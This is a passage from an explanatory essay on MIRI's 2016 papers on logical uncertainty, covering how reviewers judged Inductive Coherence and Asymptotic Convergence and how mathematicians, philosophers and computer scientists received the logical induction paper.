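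*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) therefore studies approximations. Its program M takes a number n and a statement f, and returns a probability M(n, f). As n grows, M runs for longer and M(n, f) approaches a final value. Earlier researchers had required only that the final values be coherent. This requirement is weak because M could meet it while returning nonsensical probabilities for f until it found a proof, and only then returning 1.

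Inductive coherence rules this out where there is a pattern that a fast program can find. Suppose a program writes an endless list of statements and reaches the nth in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. M has to meet three conditions:

- The probability that M gives to a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each statement on such a list provably implies the next, the probability that M gives to the nth statement at stage n settles on some value.
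- If there are three such lists, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, the probabilities that M gives these statements at stage n tend to a total of 1.

These conditions imply that if a list contains only theorems, the probability of the nth theorem must tend to 1, even if the proofs grow so fast that M has no chance of finding them in time. The argument compares this list with two others that each repeat a contradiction forever. Exactly one of the three nth statements is always true, so their probabilities tend to a total of 1. The probabilities of the two contradictions tend to 0, so the theorem's must tend to 1.

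Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the conditions. It runs random programs, treats their output as mathematical claims, and throws out a program's claims if a limited search finds a contradiction with those already accepted. The probability of a claim is the chance that it ends up among those accepted.

Neither outside reviewer disputed the mathematics. One did not find the results particularly interesting and saw no reason to think these conditions were the right ones. The reviewer asked, for example, why anyone should care about lists in which each statement implies the next. This reviewer also saw no obvious way for a user to put in prior beliefs, and asked what the final probability meant for a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

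Two of the reviewer's objections concerned practical use. The first was the running time, which was double-exponential in n. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps needs about four billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6, so anyone with a decision to make would have to stop at a small n. The reviewer also suspected that no program could determine how close M(n, f) was to its final value at that point.

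The suspicion is correct. Suppose a program could tell whether M(n, f) was within, say, 0.1 of its final value. One could increase n until the test succeeded, then check whether M(n, f) was above or below one half. Theorems would always come out above and refutable statements below, and the procedure would always stop, even for statements that can be neither proved nor refuted. Logicians have long known that no program can sort the statements of arithmetic this way.

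Soares replied to the objection about speed by saying that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning, such as Solomonoff induction, are not computable, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which he saw as progress. He did not directly answer the objection about stopping early, which is harder to dismiss. A slow method with a known margin of error can at least serve as a standard for faster methods, but M gives no margin of error at any particular stage.

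The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but considered the paper's importance partly a matter of taste. They wanted to see natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness. He offered the example of arithmetic, which has infinitely many induction axioms. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as separate guesses and so give probability zero to all of them being true together. Those methods therefore cannot be used to reason from the axioms.

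This reviewer thought the paper aimed to meet both of MIRI's requirements for a distant digit of π. Inductive coherence meets only the first, that the ten probabilities sum to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues said in their conclusion that they had no reason to expect their method to meet the second, that each probability be 1/10. A method Garrabrant had published with a different group of colleagues in 2016 could meet it, but it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two methods.

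The reviewer who raised objections about practical use had also looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but described MIRI's researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", and asked readers to take this with a huge grain of salt. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately looked for problems that did not suit the established methods of computer science, because some might be important and fairly easy but remain unsolved for lack of attention. This explains the strange choice of problems but does not show that it was a good one. As evidence that it was, Soares pointed to later results, including logical induction.

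The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it better written than the average conference paper but saw little in it about safety. The definition guarantees that a reasoner will eventually exploit certain patterns, so it describes the reasoner's strength. A weaker system that misses those patterns can be safe if it is suitably unsure of itself. An inductively coherent system can be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the error with more computing time, but a real system has to act before then.

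As an example of better research, the advisor cited work on Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers corrected this bias with a variant called double Q-learning, which improved the performance of real systems. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He said he was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not pursuing perfect reasoning for its own sake.

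The advisor had already allowed for a benefit of that kind. They thought the paper would be valuable only if it contained ideas that other researchers could reuse. They were not optimistic that it did, but considered it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. They rated the paper between "less promising than usual" and having "no special claim to relevance". They were a little more interested in MIRI's discovery that its two ways of handling logical uncertainty were hard to reconcile.

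### *Asymptotic Convergence*

In online learning, a program makes a series of predictions and gets feedback after each one on whether it was right. It usually draws on a set of forecasters, which researchers call experts, and the goal is to do nearly as well as the best of them. The program's regret is its total error minus the best expert's. A good algorithm's average regret per prediction shrinks to zero.

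*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) applies online learning to computations that take longer and longer to run. For example, a program might have to guess whether the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on digits of π are sevens, and learn each answer only when a computer has calculated that digit, so the delay between guess and answer grows without limit.

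They show with an example that ordinary regret then becomes a poor guide. Someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction of the result, then flips another and asks for ten, then a third and asks for a hundred. Each result is revealed only after all the predictions about that coin are in. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is always a 50% chance of heads, which has a penalty of 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty gets a penalty of either 0 or 1 per prediction.

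The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far. If it lands heads, the gambler who always bets on heads has a total penalty of at most about a tenth of the number of predictions, while the sensible forecaster's is a quarter. If it lands tails, a gambler who always bets on tails is ahead instead. One of the two gamblers is therefore always well ahead of the sensible forecaster, and no algorithm can keep its average regret against both of them near zero.

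EvOp, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, compares experts in pairs and counts only some of their predictions. After counting one, it waits for the answer before counting another, so each coin counts at most once. The gambler then falls steadily behind, with an average penalty of 1/2 compared with the rival's 1/4. EvOp applies a small handicap to experts further down its list, then copies the expert whose worst score against any rival is best.

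Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some expert makes the best possible forecasts on a certain subset of the questions, EvOp's predictions on that subset converge to the expert's. They add that calling their bounds on the time this takes "weak" would be an understatement. In the coin example, a hundred comparisons require a hundred coins, and the hundredth coin alone takes up 10^99 predictions.

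#### The gaps in the proof

One outside reviewer examined the proof closely and concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established", but suspected that considerable effort could repair the proof. The main problem was in Lemma 7, which the central result, Theorem 5, depended on. Lemma 7 was meant to show that no rival could build up a large lead over an optimal expert. Its proof treats the contest as a series of bets, none of which favours the rival on average, given what is known when the bet is placed.

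The reviewer found that the symbols for "what is known" depended on the total number of comparisons, and therefore on later events. The symbols might include information about the future, in which case the bets need not be fair. Garrabrant and colleagues had also applied a bound to a random number, although the bound holds only for a number fixed in advance. They had assumed without proof that their variables formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next step depends only on the current one.

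Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor confirmed in published errata that each bet used only the information available at the time, and that the variables did form a Markov chain. MIRI also updated the preprint, in which the main theorem still holds. In a footnote, it now concedes that one variable is "somewhat ill-defined" and defines it more precisely. The proof now bounds the probability for each possible number of comparisons and adds up the bounds, much as the reviewer had suggested.

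The reviewer also found a mistake in the account of earlier research. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that previous studies had assumed bounded delays, but a 2013 result by Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári allows delays to grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of predictions. The updated preprint still describes that work as assuming bounded delays. The coin example falls outside the 2013 result because its delays grow in proportion to the number of predictions.

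#### A simpler algorithm

The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not tried the simplest standard method, exponentially weighted averaging. It averages the experts' predictions, giving each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as its total penalty grows. The reviewer thought this method should handle delays as well as any other.

Soares replied that the coin example was designed to defeat it. The experts in this case are the two gamblers and the sensible forecaster. When a long run of predictions ends in heads, the gambler on heads leads by an amount proportional to the number of predictions so far. Exponential weights then give that gambler almost all the influence, so the blend predicts heads with near certainty for the next coin, even though that coin is fair. After tails, the gambler on tails dominates instead. Counting later predictions for less is a natural remedy, but it fails if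 the runs grow faster, for example if the kth coin requires 10^(10^k) predictions.

This was Soares's most successful technical reply. It showed that EvOp could do something a standard method could not, at least in one artificial case. But it did not resolve the reviewer's broader complaint. MIRI's question arose from a lack of computing power, and the reviewer thought it almost self-defeating to answer it with an algorithm that assumed unlimited computing power and infinitely many experts.

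#### How hard the result was

The other outside reviewer was harsher and thought the paper added "very little" to existing knowledge, because the problem was too general for a useful theory or algorithm. They estimated that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two". The reviewer who had found the gaps thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a formally correct proof.

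Both estimates describe a small piece of work, though the lower one seems too low for the complete theorem. The reviewer who gave it treated the main achievement as an algorithm that finishes in finite time. The theorem, however, states that the algorithm's predictions converge to the best ones, and the gaps were in the proof of convergence. Soares did agree that the algorithm was easy to come up with, and MIRI later said that its proof had taken less than a week.

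The harsher reviewer also doubted the coin example, believing that the sensible forecaster's regret did vanish on average, even if it was large in any particular run. Whether it vanishes depends on when one chooses the best expert. If one averages over all possible coin flips and then picks the expert with the lowest penalty, the reviewer is right, since the sensible forecaster wins. The updated preprint instead picks the best expert after each set of flips and then takes the average. By that measure, some gambler always wins and the regret never vanishes. Soares did not raise this point, and said he agreed with nearly all of the review.

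Both outside reviewers wanted MIRI to stay closer to the methods of the existing field, which has continued to work on delays. In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) show how to convert any algorithm for a broad class of online problems into one that copes with varying delays. They divide the resulting algorithm's regret into a part due to learning and a part due to the delays. This keeps the ordinary measure of success that Garrabrant and colleagues had abandoned. It does not contradict the coin example, where no algorithm can make average regret vanish.

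The advisor objected to the assumption that an optimal expert exists. If the same expert predicts both short and long computations as well as possible, then evidence from the short ones must carry over to the long ones. The advisor thought the paper had therefore assumed away most of the difficulty of logical uncertainty. They still considered logical uncertainty a very interesting topic, and thought systems with a better theory behind them were likely to be safer. But they saw too little technical contribution to rate the paper above "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance".

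Soares answered that the strong assumption was part of what made the problem solvable, since MIRI wanted a method that could be given every computation and learn to predict the predictable ones. He thought even choosing an action was a problem of this kind, because an AI system has to find the action that leads to the best outcome, and the outcome follows from facts it cannot fully work out. That is a reason to want a theory of logical uncertainty, but the advisor's point was that this paper had not brought one much closer.

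### Soares's predictions

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict whether reviewers would find each paper good, bad or "meh". The table compares Soares's probabilities for the outside reviews with the actual reviews. The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column summarises their opinions.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One, favourable: "an important milestone" |
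| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two, lukewarm to negative, with no errors found |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two, both negative, one of which found gaps in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Unpublished; "very mixed", according to Open Philanthropy |

Soares predicted the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* most accurately. He expected most reviewers to call it well written and correct, but to doubt that it was hard and to wonder what it was for. He also predicted the complaint that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications from online learning.

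Soares's prediction was least accurate for the HOL paper, which had the best reception although he had given it only a 10% chance of a good review. He expected most reviewers not to understand it and remembered it as having no AI motivation. But the paper discusses self-replacing software at length, and the outside reviewer considered the link between reflection and such software one of its main new ideas. Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found serious flaws in the proof, but did not find a false theorem.

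He made separate predictions about how the advisors would rate each paper's progress on MIRI's own agenda and its importance for AI risk. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of a good verdict on progress and a 20% chance on importance, and gave the HOL paper 50% and 15%. The advisors' ratings fitted this pattern fairly well, since they saw more merit in the HOL paper as a step in MIRI's programme than as a contribution to safety.

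### The dispute over which papers to send

MIRI's choice of these papers as some of its best work seems odd given such low expectations. MIRI later said that Beckstead had asked for its most important recent results, and that one of these was the discovery that the methods of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were hard to combine. Neither paper contained much of that discovery on its own. *Logical Induction* (2016), which grew out of efforts to combine the two methods, cites both papers as earlier attempts to say what good reasoning under logical uncertainty requires.

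Soares later called the outcome an honest miscommunication. When he told Beckstead of his low expectations, he meant to convey that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical ability, and that even the advisors would need to talk to MIRI to see why the results mattered. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence. MIRI was then surprised by how much weight the grant decision gave to the advisors' reviews, a reaction Open Philanthropy had not expected.

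MIRI had few other papers to choose from, since it had published only about ten on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Soares said that if the aim had been to impress academics, he might have chosen a paper by Critch on cooperation between programs and the "grain of truth" paper that Open Philanthropy left out. He had given the "grain of truth" paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. The reviews therefore probably understate the quality of MIRI's best mathematics in that period, though they are a fairer test of the work MIRI considered important.

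Gregory Lewis, a critic within the effective altruism movement, was surprised that MIRI had not sent its best papers by academic standards. He thought this was a mistake because donors' main worry about an organisation with so few publications was the technical quality of its work. He also rejected the idea that the reviewers had simply not understood the research. Two of the people involved, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had studied its research at length. If even they remained unconvinced, Lewis wrote, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

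### Yudkowsky's case for simple ideas

In a note that Soares reproduces, Yudkowsky argues against measuring safety research by its difficulty, because he thought most progress so far had consisted of seeing problems clearly. He gave the example of an AI's off switch, which people used to joke might be dangerous to hold. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, then proposed a way to make an AI system indifferent to whether anyone switched it off. The proposal did not work, but its readers knew that there was an unsolved problem and what a solution would have to achieve.

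Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores. Such a technique might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with it themselves. If one of MIRI's current solutions looked hard, he took this as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand.

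If Yudkowsky was right, the estimate that a student could derive EvOp in a day or two is weak evidence about its value. But his argument also weakens the best review MIRI received. The outside reviewer admired the HOL paper partly because so few people could have written it, and Yudkowsky did not consider that kind of difficulty a merit.

The argument has a limit, because useful ideas can look simple even if most simple-looking ideas are not useful. Difficulty therefore cannot tell them apart, and Yudkowsky suggested asking instead whether the work makes people see an important problem that they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers can judge that. The advisor on *Inductive Coherence* looked for reusable insight and did not expect to find much. The advisor on *Asymptotic Convergence* thought that the paper assumed away the central difficulty, and neither advisor marked MIRI down for doing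 easy mathematics.

### Whether the predictions protect the work

If MIRI was right that even good research would probably leave reviewers unimpressed, a disappointing review is only weak evidence that a paper lacks value. Soares gave *Asymptotic Convergence* a 92% chance of falling short of "good" with an outside reviewer. Because he thought the work was worth doing, this is roughly the chance that a valuable paper of this type would disappoint. Even if a worthless paper would always disappoint, a disappointing review is only about 1.09 times as likely for a worthless paper as for a valuable one. A donor who initially thought the paper was 50% likely to be valuable should lower that probability to about 48%. For *Inductive Coherence*, which Soares gave an 80% chance of disappointing, it would fall to about 44%.

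This protection depends on the accuracy of the figures, however. An organisation that produced worthless research could sincerely make the same forecast. To rely on Soares's numbers, a donor would need some evidence that he could predict how academics respond to good work, and five published reviews of three papers are too few to provide it. His largest error, on the HOL paper, also weakens the forecast, because it suggests that an outside expert could appreciate MIRI's work just by reading it, without long conversations, when it was technically strong.

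The forecast also covers only the overall verdicts, so it does not weaken the reviewers' reasons, many of which a trained reader can check. Lemma 7 had gaps and M(n, f) comes with no margin of error, whatever one thinks of the work. MIRI acted on some of these criticisms, for example by correcting the proof. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence about the limits of these particular results than about the promise of the whole programme.

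Soares did name an observation that would have counted against him. He would be "very surprised" if an advisor understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result, and still thought that it had no bearing on the question. Nobody reported this. The advisor on *Asymptotic Convergence* came closest, but was not entirely sure which obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind. This condition is hard to meet because MIRI can always attribute a critic's disagreement to incomplete understanding. Soares suggested a better test, which was to see whether MIRI's mathematical intuitions eventually led to solved problems.

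Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not think better of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) states that it had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the research the year before, so the nine reviews it had commissioned had not settled the matter. By 2017 it had seen how experts received logical induction, and its opinion of the research had improved. Lewis lost the bet, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

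## Logical induction and how experts received it

MIRI released *Logical Induction* on 12 September 2016, six days after announcing Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy had been unable to send the result to outside reviewers. The 130-page paper, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. Its single method does what the two earlier preprints could do only separately. Several well-known researchers praised the paper or took it up, mostly as mathematics or philosophy and without a view on whether it would make AI safer.

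### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant's team treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as "the 1,000th digit of π is a 7", has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents. The prices change each day as the reasoner continues to think.

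The idea comes from an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made for the ordinary rules of probability in the early twentieth century. They said that a person whose probabilities break those rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner does not know can set one up. Only a reasoner who knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would be safe. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker standard, and Garrabrant's team supplied one by limiting how much computation the bookmaker can do.

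Their market also has a deductive process and traders. The deductive process is a program that adds proved sentences to a growing list, which slowly settles the bets. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that turns each day's prices into orders to buy or sell. It is efficient if the time it takes to write its instructions for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

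A trader exploits the market if the possible total values of its cash and shares, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A value is possible on a given day if it comes from a labelling of sentences as true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by that day. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and a program that produces such prices is a logical inductor.

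This definition counts profits on sentences that nobody settles. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process later proves "A or B", at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every remaining labelling, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if nobody ever proves A or B alone. Prices must therefore respect logical relations between sentences.

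The prices must also reflect patterns in which sentences are true. Suppose that a fast program can list sentences of a certain kind, that 90% of them are true, and that a share in each costs 50 cents. A trader that buys these shares gets back 90 cents a share on average, a gain of 40 cents. After 1,000 settled shares it is about $400 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. It can limit its losses by waiting for the deductive process to settle one share before it buys the next.

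The price therefore cannot stay at 50 cents. A trader can profit by buying if the price stays below 90 cents by a fixed margin, and by selling if it stays above by a fixed margin, so only prices that approach 90 cents satisfy the criterion. The 90% must also hold for whichever sentences the trader buys, so the theorem covers only lists from which no efficient rule can pick out a subset with a different frequency of truth. If the distant digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

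### Finding prices that defeat every trader

The criterion would be of little use if no program could satisfy it, and satisfying it is hard. A program must set prices that none of infinitely many efficient traders can exploit, and each day's prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on those prices.

Because of this circularity, there may be no price that satisfies the traders. One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is below 50 cents, in which case traders should buy, and false otherwise, in which case they should sell. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price satisfies them. Garrabrant's team therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in an order. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents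 must then do neither at some price in between.

To do this for many sentences at once, they use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It states that any continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. The rule here takes a list of prices between 0 and 1 and adjusts each one:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy

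Sales count as negative purchases, and the rule raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. At prices that the rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm approximates these prices by searching through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1.

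That method defeats only one trader, so the algorithm combines all the traders into one. On day n, it includes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. It makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and prevents each copy from losing more than its budget. It then divides the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(k+b), which limits the combined trader's total loss to $2.

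Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. Its losses are limited, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and its other losses cannot exceed $2, so its gains are unlimited too. But the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

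### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. Garrabrant's team designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow. This is their best evidence that the no-exploitation criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had seen no reason to think that paper's conditions were the right ones. The new result partly answers that objection, because a single condition, justified independently, implies the ten others.

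One consequence is that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. The final prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. They are $1 for theorems, $0 for sentences the axioms refute, and something in between for sentences the axioms leave undecided.

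Like the method in *Inductive Coherence*, a logical inductor can recognise a pattern long before anyone proves the individual cases. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each n, running the program would prove the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", but this might take 10^n days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these sentences at a discount and waiting for them to pay out. Garrabrant's team compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting new ones.

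Logical inductors meet both of the requirements, on logical relations and on observed patterns, that MIRI had been unable to reconcile early in 2016.

Because a logical inductor is a program, some sentences describe its own prices, and it develops accurate beliefs about these sentences too. For example, as n grows, the day-n price of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents" gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its later giving a sentence a probability above 95%, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about 95%.

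These results bear on the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a system that relies on proof from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. For any computable function f and any large enough n, a logical inductor for ordinary arithmetic assigns high probability by day n to the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction that is f(n) symbols or shorter. It never becomes certain that arithmetic has no contradiction at all, so the result is compatible with Gödel's theorem. Garrabrant's team thought self-trust deserved its own paper and did not show how an agent could use it to approve a successor.

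### Slow running and unknown deadlines

*Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day the algorithm searches by brute force for prices that a growing number of traders cannot exploit. Garrabrant's team did not give a running time, partly because it depends on the search order. They compared their method with Solomonoff induction, whose basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is shared by many practical prediction methods. They hoped that logical induction would inspire practical methods in the same way.

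A more basic limit, which applies to every logical inductor, is that no program can compute how soon the prices become good. A program that could do so would also make it possible to test whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. *Inductive Coherence* had the same weakness for much the same reason.

Early prices can be absurd, since the theorems rule out such mistakes only in the long run. Garrabrant's team give the example of an inductor that on day 17 prices a sentence B at 1 cent and "A and B" at 12 cents, which would imply that A has a probability of 1,200% if B is true.

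Even in the long run, the guarantees weaken if true and false sentences come in ever longer streaks, as in the coin example from *Asymptotic Convergence*. The average price of these sentences is guaranteed to repeatedly come close to the proportion that are true, but it may be far from that proportion in between.

One of the five properties that Garrabrant's team did not establish is becoming certain of a general law after seeing all its instances, which no reasoner can do if it is also computable and logically consistent in the limit. The algorithm also lacks efficiency and any ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. The team considered it unclear whether the algorithm gives sensible answers to questions about impossible situations, or gives a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

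Garrabrant's team said they hoped an ideal method would help scientists build reliable practical methods for AI, as MIRI's agenda had argued using the example of Shannon's chess program. The theorems are about beliefs and don't cover what an agent with those beliefs would want or do. A reader could accept all of them and still doubt that the ideal method would help anyone build a safe system.

### Reactions from mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists

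In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Qiaochu Yuan (2016) explained the paper to readers of the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. Yuan was excited about the ideas and hoped more mathematicians would pay attention to them. Mathematicians often use informal probability arguments to support conjectures, such as the conjecture that there are no Fermat primes beyond the few already known. Yuan speculated that logical induction might explain why such arguments carry weight.

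Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of efficient computation, recommended the paper on his widely read blog in *Stuff That's Happened* (2016). His readers had often asked how anyone could sensibly assign a probability to a digit of π. He called the paper "sophisticated" and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers. He was a sympathetic reader, since Garrabrant's team had drawn on his earlier essay about why philosophers should care about computational complexity. He gave the paper one paragraph, which he said could not do it justice, and expressed no view on its value for AI safety.

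The philosopher David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was less satisfied. Commenting on Yuan's post, he argued that mathematicians form their expectations largely by analogy. For example, experts had no settled opinion on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture, none of it directly about Poincaré's, then persuaded most of them that both were true. Corfield thought where such reasoned beliefs come from was one of the most interesting parts of the subject, and that logical induction seemed to offer little on it.

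Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does detect one kind of analogy. If a fast program can list pairs of sentences that are usually both true or both false, the inductor's prices for the two sentences in each pair will converge, except where it has found a more accurate way to tell them apart. He added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow a procedure that an efficient program could carry out, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements.

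The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies fit into two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Yuan thought Corfield's question belonged mainly to cognitive science, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. Benson-Tilsen's argument is sound, but it guarantees only that the prices eventually catch up with a good mathematician's judgments. It does not explain how anyone finds a useful analogy, which is what Corfield wanted to know.

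The physicist Matt Leifer raised a more radical objection in a comment on Aaronson's post, calling the whole problem a "pseudo problem". He read the Dutch book argument as requiring a rational person to avoid only bets they believe are sure to lose. Mathematicians could then bet on either side of the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, because they did not know which side was sure to lose.

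Leifer accepted that this would damage the standard mathematics of probability. For instance, the chance of "red or green" would equal the chance of red plus the chance of green only for someone who believed that nothing could be both. He thought this was right, since the next car might be red with green racing stripes. He saw logical induction as describing one set of beliefs that would lead someone to reason from patterns in mathematics, and did not think that every rational person had to hold them.

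Another commenter, Corey, replied that Leifer's informal approach does not help people who want to prove things about AI systems, because they need probabilities for statements in a formal language. Leifer's reading removes the charge of irrationality but does not help the mathematician choose a probability. The logical induction criterion gives some guidance, at least in the long run, so it remains useful even to someone who agrees with Leifer about the Dutch book.

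The mathematicians Terence Tao and John Baez also commented on Yuan's post, though neither assessed the paper. Tao mentioned the computer scientist Boaz Barak's different approach, which would build this kind of uncertainty into the theory of computational complexity, and said it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended the economics literature on bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers who must take their own thinking time into account. He expected a theory of probability for mathematical statements to be important for developing AI that can do mathematics. That is a reason to expect the subject to make AI more capable, but he did not mention safety.

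Soares replied to Baez that he was hopeful logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He listed three areas where it might help: game theory for players with limited reasoning power, deciding which computations are worth running, and decision theory. His example from decision theory was the program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. MIRI's agenda had raised this problem in 2014, and logical induction had not solved it.

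### The conference paper and the university talks

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version of the logical induction paper. It was presented at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a refereed conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers, which gave the result a place in the academic literature that much of MIRI's work lacked. The short paper omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the 130-page full version. Its acceptance is therefore better evidence that specialists found the result new and interesting than that a referee had checked the full version.

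The TARK paper opens with the twin prime conjecture and Bayes' theorem, and relates the criterion to earlier work by logicians and philosophers. A referee could judge it without any opinion about AI risk, as MIRI had hoped in 2013 when it chose to concentrate on mathematics. The paper lists only the 12 properties that logical inductors have, and the five they lack are in the full version. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the paper, that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". They thought a more principled understanding of those updates might still be possible, which would benefit a theory meant to help people understand advanced reasoners.

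University seminars also covered the result. The University of Cambridge's *Logical Uncertainty* session discussed how much related evidence should change one's belief in an unproved statement, using as an example Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. It covered several simple approaches that fail before turning to logical induction. Another Cambridge talk, *Logical Induction*, went through the algorithm's properties and construction and ended with the result's implications for value alignment. This shows some interest in the connection with safety, which the discussions on the two blogs had largely left out.

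### The unnamed reviewer

The most influential opinion of logical induction was given privately. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that a machine-learning researcher had given the work a "very positive" review, and that this was a main reason it increased its support for MIRI. It did not name the reviewer, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisors, and the machine-learning community generally, considered them outstanding.

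Open Philanthropy had looked for such a person before, but had found nobody who met all these conditions to a similar extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. The review therefore carried weight because the reviewer came from the field that Open Philanthropy thought safety research should stay close to, and was not a logician or philosopher who might be expected to enjoy the mathematics for its own sake. But it was one person's opinion, and the earlier search suggests that this enthusiasm was unusual among leading machine-learning researchers.

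Open Philanthropy reported the reviewer's verdict without the reasoning behind it, so donors could not tell, for instance, whether the reviewer mainly admired the theorems or also expected them to help with real AI systems. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, based on most of its technical advisors' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

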